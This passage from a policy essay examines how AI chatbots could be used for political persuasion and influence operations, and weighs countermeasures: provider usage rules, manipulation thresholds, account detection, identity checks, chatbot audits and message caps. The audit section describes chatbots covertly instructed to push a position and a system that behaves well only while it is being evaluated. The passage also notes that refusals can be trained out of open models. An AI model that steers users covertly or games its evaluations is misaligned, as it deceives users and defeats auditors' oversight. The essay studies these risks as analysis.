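Anthropic had a similar ban in 2024, when it prohibited using Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue, or to ask for votes or money. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that the company later replaced its blanket prohibitions on political content with limits on deceptive or disruptive uses. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes tests in which writing campaign content now counts as a legitimate request. So a bot that honestly says it works for the Rivera campaign breaks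 OpenAI's rules but would probably be acceptable to Anthropic.

OpenAI's approach is easier to enforce, because a reviewer only has to recognise mass campaigning. Anthropic's allows honest uses but requires someone to detect deception. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections, and they handled 100% and 99.8% of them appropriately. But a covert operator can request ordinary news articles one at a time without revealing that the newspaper they are for is fake. Anthropic removed nine influence operations in the months around those tests, so the operators had evidently got useful work out of Claude before Anthropic caught them.

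Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, also bans several forms of deception, including impersonation, misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing off AI content as human work in order to deceive.

All these rules are promises that a company can change. OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners, and Anthropic relaxed its ban within about a year. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* notes that the right also accuses AI companies of bias against conservatives, which makes any action they take on elections politically risky.

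The rules mostly restrict the provider's customers, although the risk of hidden steering comes from the provider itself. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT not to manipulate users or hide viewpoints to nudge them, and it tests its models for political bias. That is the right commitment, but OpenAI itself checks whether it has kept it.

### Thresholds for dangerous persuasion

Some companies also test how manipulative a model is before they release it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the "critical capability levels" in its safety framework, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes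 contexts". The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Google DeepMind tests for manipulation with randomised experiments similar to those on persuasion, but only some of the chatbots have explicit instructions to manipulate. The experiments measure both how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries to. In March 2026, the company still called its manipulation threshold "exploratory" (Google DeepMind, 2026).

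The definition gives no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether a chatbot that moves opinions by 10 or 15 points in a survey meets it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the whole framework for relying on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Tests of this kind also measure only the effect per conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* recommends that evaluators also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use.

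OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion in April 2025 from the risks it tracks in its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe harm. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. There is a reasonable case for this, because whether AI persuasion does damage depends heavily on who uses it and how many people they reach, and a usage rule can address both. The drawback is that no finding about a new model's persuasiveness would by itself trigger the framework's safeguards.

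The EU has partly reversed that choice. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it meets its legal duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcing the Act.

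### Models that anyone can download

The usage rules can't stop someone who runs an open model on their own machines. The developer may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but anyone who downloads it can train those refusals out. The experiments showed that even a small open model can be persuasive.

Article 5 of the AI Act still applies, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices. But to enforce it, a regulator would have to find the operator through the accounts, phone numbers or payments. Limits on an operator's access to people are therefore likely to work better than limits on access to models.

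### Finding coordinated accounts

Schroeder and colleagues, who warned about AI swarms, propose that platforms monitor live traffic for accounts that coordinate in statistically unlikely ways, and that outsiders audit the results. Removing such accounts reduces how many people an operator can contact or how many read its posts. The monitors would look at behaviour rather than content, so no official would have to decide what is true.

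False alarms are a serious problem because fake accounts are usually rare. r/changemyview has almost four million users, and the Zurich researchers ran 34 accounts there. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags one real user in a thousand:

- fake accounts flagged: 34 × 90% ≈ 31
- real users flagged: 4,000,000 × 0.1% = 4,000

Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be fake. Looking for groups of accounts should work better than judging them one at a time, but real people coordinate too. Union members who all post on the night of a strike vote could easily look like a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues concede that a careful operator could also train its bots to imitate that pattern.

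Platforms may not look very hard for fake accounts, since these add to the activity figures that bring in advertising money. The article suggests removing platforms that don't comply from app stores and advertising markets. This would put pressure on companies, but it would also give governments a way to punish platforms they dislike.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Identity checks affect the same two terms by limiting how many accounts one operator can have. They address false consensus most directly. In the earlier example of ten endorsements for a bypass, a resident with ten accounts would have only one.

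Schroeder and colleagues call stronger proof of identity one of the most promising measures but "no panacea". Millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers also need to stay anonymous. Cryptography could help them by letting them prove that they are real people without revealing who they are.

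Proving that a person owns an account doesn't prove that the person writes the posts. The construction company could ask ten employees to lend their accounts to an AI. Scam compounds hold hundreds of real people who could pass a check, some of them under threat. The article also mentions a symbolic subscription fee. At a dollar a month, the thousand or so accounts on the Malaysian platform would cost $12,000 a year, which would deter a hobbyist but is unlikely to deter a political client.

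### An observatory for influence operations

Schroeder and colleagues also want an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would collect evidence in a standard form and publish verified reports of incidents. It would have no power to punish anyone. It would not directly change any term of the formula, but platforms and regulators could use its reports to cut an operator's reach, and researchers might finally get figures on how many people read or answered the bots.

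For example, an independent body could have examined the evidence in the dispute over who ran the Malaysian platform. But it would depend on AI companies and platforms to share their records, and would see little of what happens in private chats. An observatory that learns only about public posts would give a misleading picture, because the largest AI-run conversations uncovered so far took place inside dating apps.

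### Audits of a chatbot's answers

A provider can steer its own users only through what its chatbot writes, and anyone can ask a chatbot questions. Velez and colleagues therefore suggest that independent auditors regularly send the same prompts and check whether the answers become more political. These audits target the effect per conversation by making it riskier for a provider to instruct its chatbot to persuade.

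An audit needs surprisingly few prompts. In their experiment, the chatbot with the hidden instruction raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. Suppose an ordinary chatbot would do so in 1%, and the auditor's prompts resemble what users normally ask. A common rule of thumb gives the number of conversations needed before and after the change:

16 × average share × (1 − average share) ÷ difference²

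16 × 0.022 × 0.978 ÷ 0.024² ≈ 600

At 28 cents each, 1,200 conversations would cost about $340. Detecting that a chatbot is arguing for a position is far easier than measuring whether it persuaded anyone.

The auditor has to pick the right subject to test from thousands of possibilities. Companies also update their models constantly, so answers will change for innocent reasons. The hardest problem is that a chatbot may behave differently for auditors. A provider could limit the instruction to users in one state or users with a long history, and a new test account would be in neither group. The European Commission gives a related example of deception, in which a system recognises that it is being evaluated and behaves well until the evaluation ends. Auditors could recruit ordinary users to donate their conversations.

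### Caps on speed and volume

The experiment that slowed an AI to human speed and length suggests another limit. The restrictions cut the AI's effect per conversation by 30%, from 13.8 points to about 9.7, which erased its lead over coached debaters. But the AI was still as persuasive as an elite debater, and it could still talk to thousands of people at once. An operator could make up the loss by holding 42% more conversations.

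A speed limit would also be very unpopular. People want long, fast answers when they ask for code or a summary, and a provider can't reliably tell which conversations are meant to persuade. Limiting only outbound campaign bots would be more practical, though operators could avoid the limit by running an open model.

Caps on the number of messages limit how many people an operator can contact. A campaign loses reach in proportion to the reduction in messages, but fraud can stay profitable. If a cap reduced a fraudster's texts from 2.5 million to 250,000, they would cost $2,500 at a cent each, and one victim who lost $10,000 would cover that four times over. Raising the price of a message would still hurt campaigns more than fraudsters. At a dollar per text, a fraudster would break even with one such victim in every 10,000 people contacted, while a campaign with Vector Political's reply rate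 would pay about $100 for each conversation. A cap also needs some form of identity check, or the operator will open more accounts.

### Free speech

In the United States, a legal limit on political persuasion would face a harder test than a disclosure rule, because it stops people from speaking instead of making them add information. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending partly because spending less means communicating less. A cap on a campaign's messages is open to the same objection. Congress also couldn't easily ban a bot's false claims, since the court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that statements don't lose constitutional protection just because they are false. Congress can ban fraud, because the liar takes something of value.

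OpenAI can ban campaign chatbots because the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. As a result, the strictest American limit on how candidates may use AI to talk to voters is a clause in a private contract, which voters did not approve and the company can remove.

The objection has less force against rules about fake identity. People can express an opinion without a thousand fake personas, and removing the personas doesn't silence the person who made them. But platforms will sometimes remove real people by mistake, and an official who can order removals may target real people deliberately. Schroeder and colleagues are especially wary of governments answering propaganda with "defensive" AI agents, which could easily become tools for suppressing dissent.

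### Useful persuasion and small campaigns

Limits on persuasion can also block beneficial persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of the single open conversation about basic income. A cap on speed and length would probably weaken those conversations too, since they rely on detailed facts.

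Article 5 avoids this problem through its harm condition. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It considers the chatbot outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit is lasting. The harm condition also protects the covert political chatbot. People who think manipulation is wrong in itself will find Article 5 too permissive.

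Rules like OpenAI's may favour established campaigns, which can afford to pay people for conversations that a bot would hold at less than a tenth of the cost. A first-time candidate loses more from a ban on such bots than a senator with paid staff and a thousand volunteers. The advantage is smaller than the difference in cost suggests, because either candidate would still have to pay for about a hundred texts per conversation.

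Identity checks and audits add little to the cost of honest campaigning, so they probably do less to protect incumbents. It is less certain that legislators will adopt them. Schroeder and colleagues point out that politicians and parties are among the most prolific sources of manipulative content, and argue that any safeguards have to cover campaigns, officeholders and their contractors.
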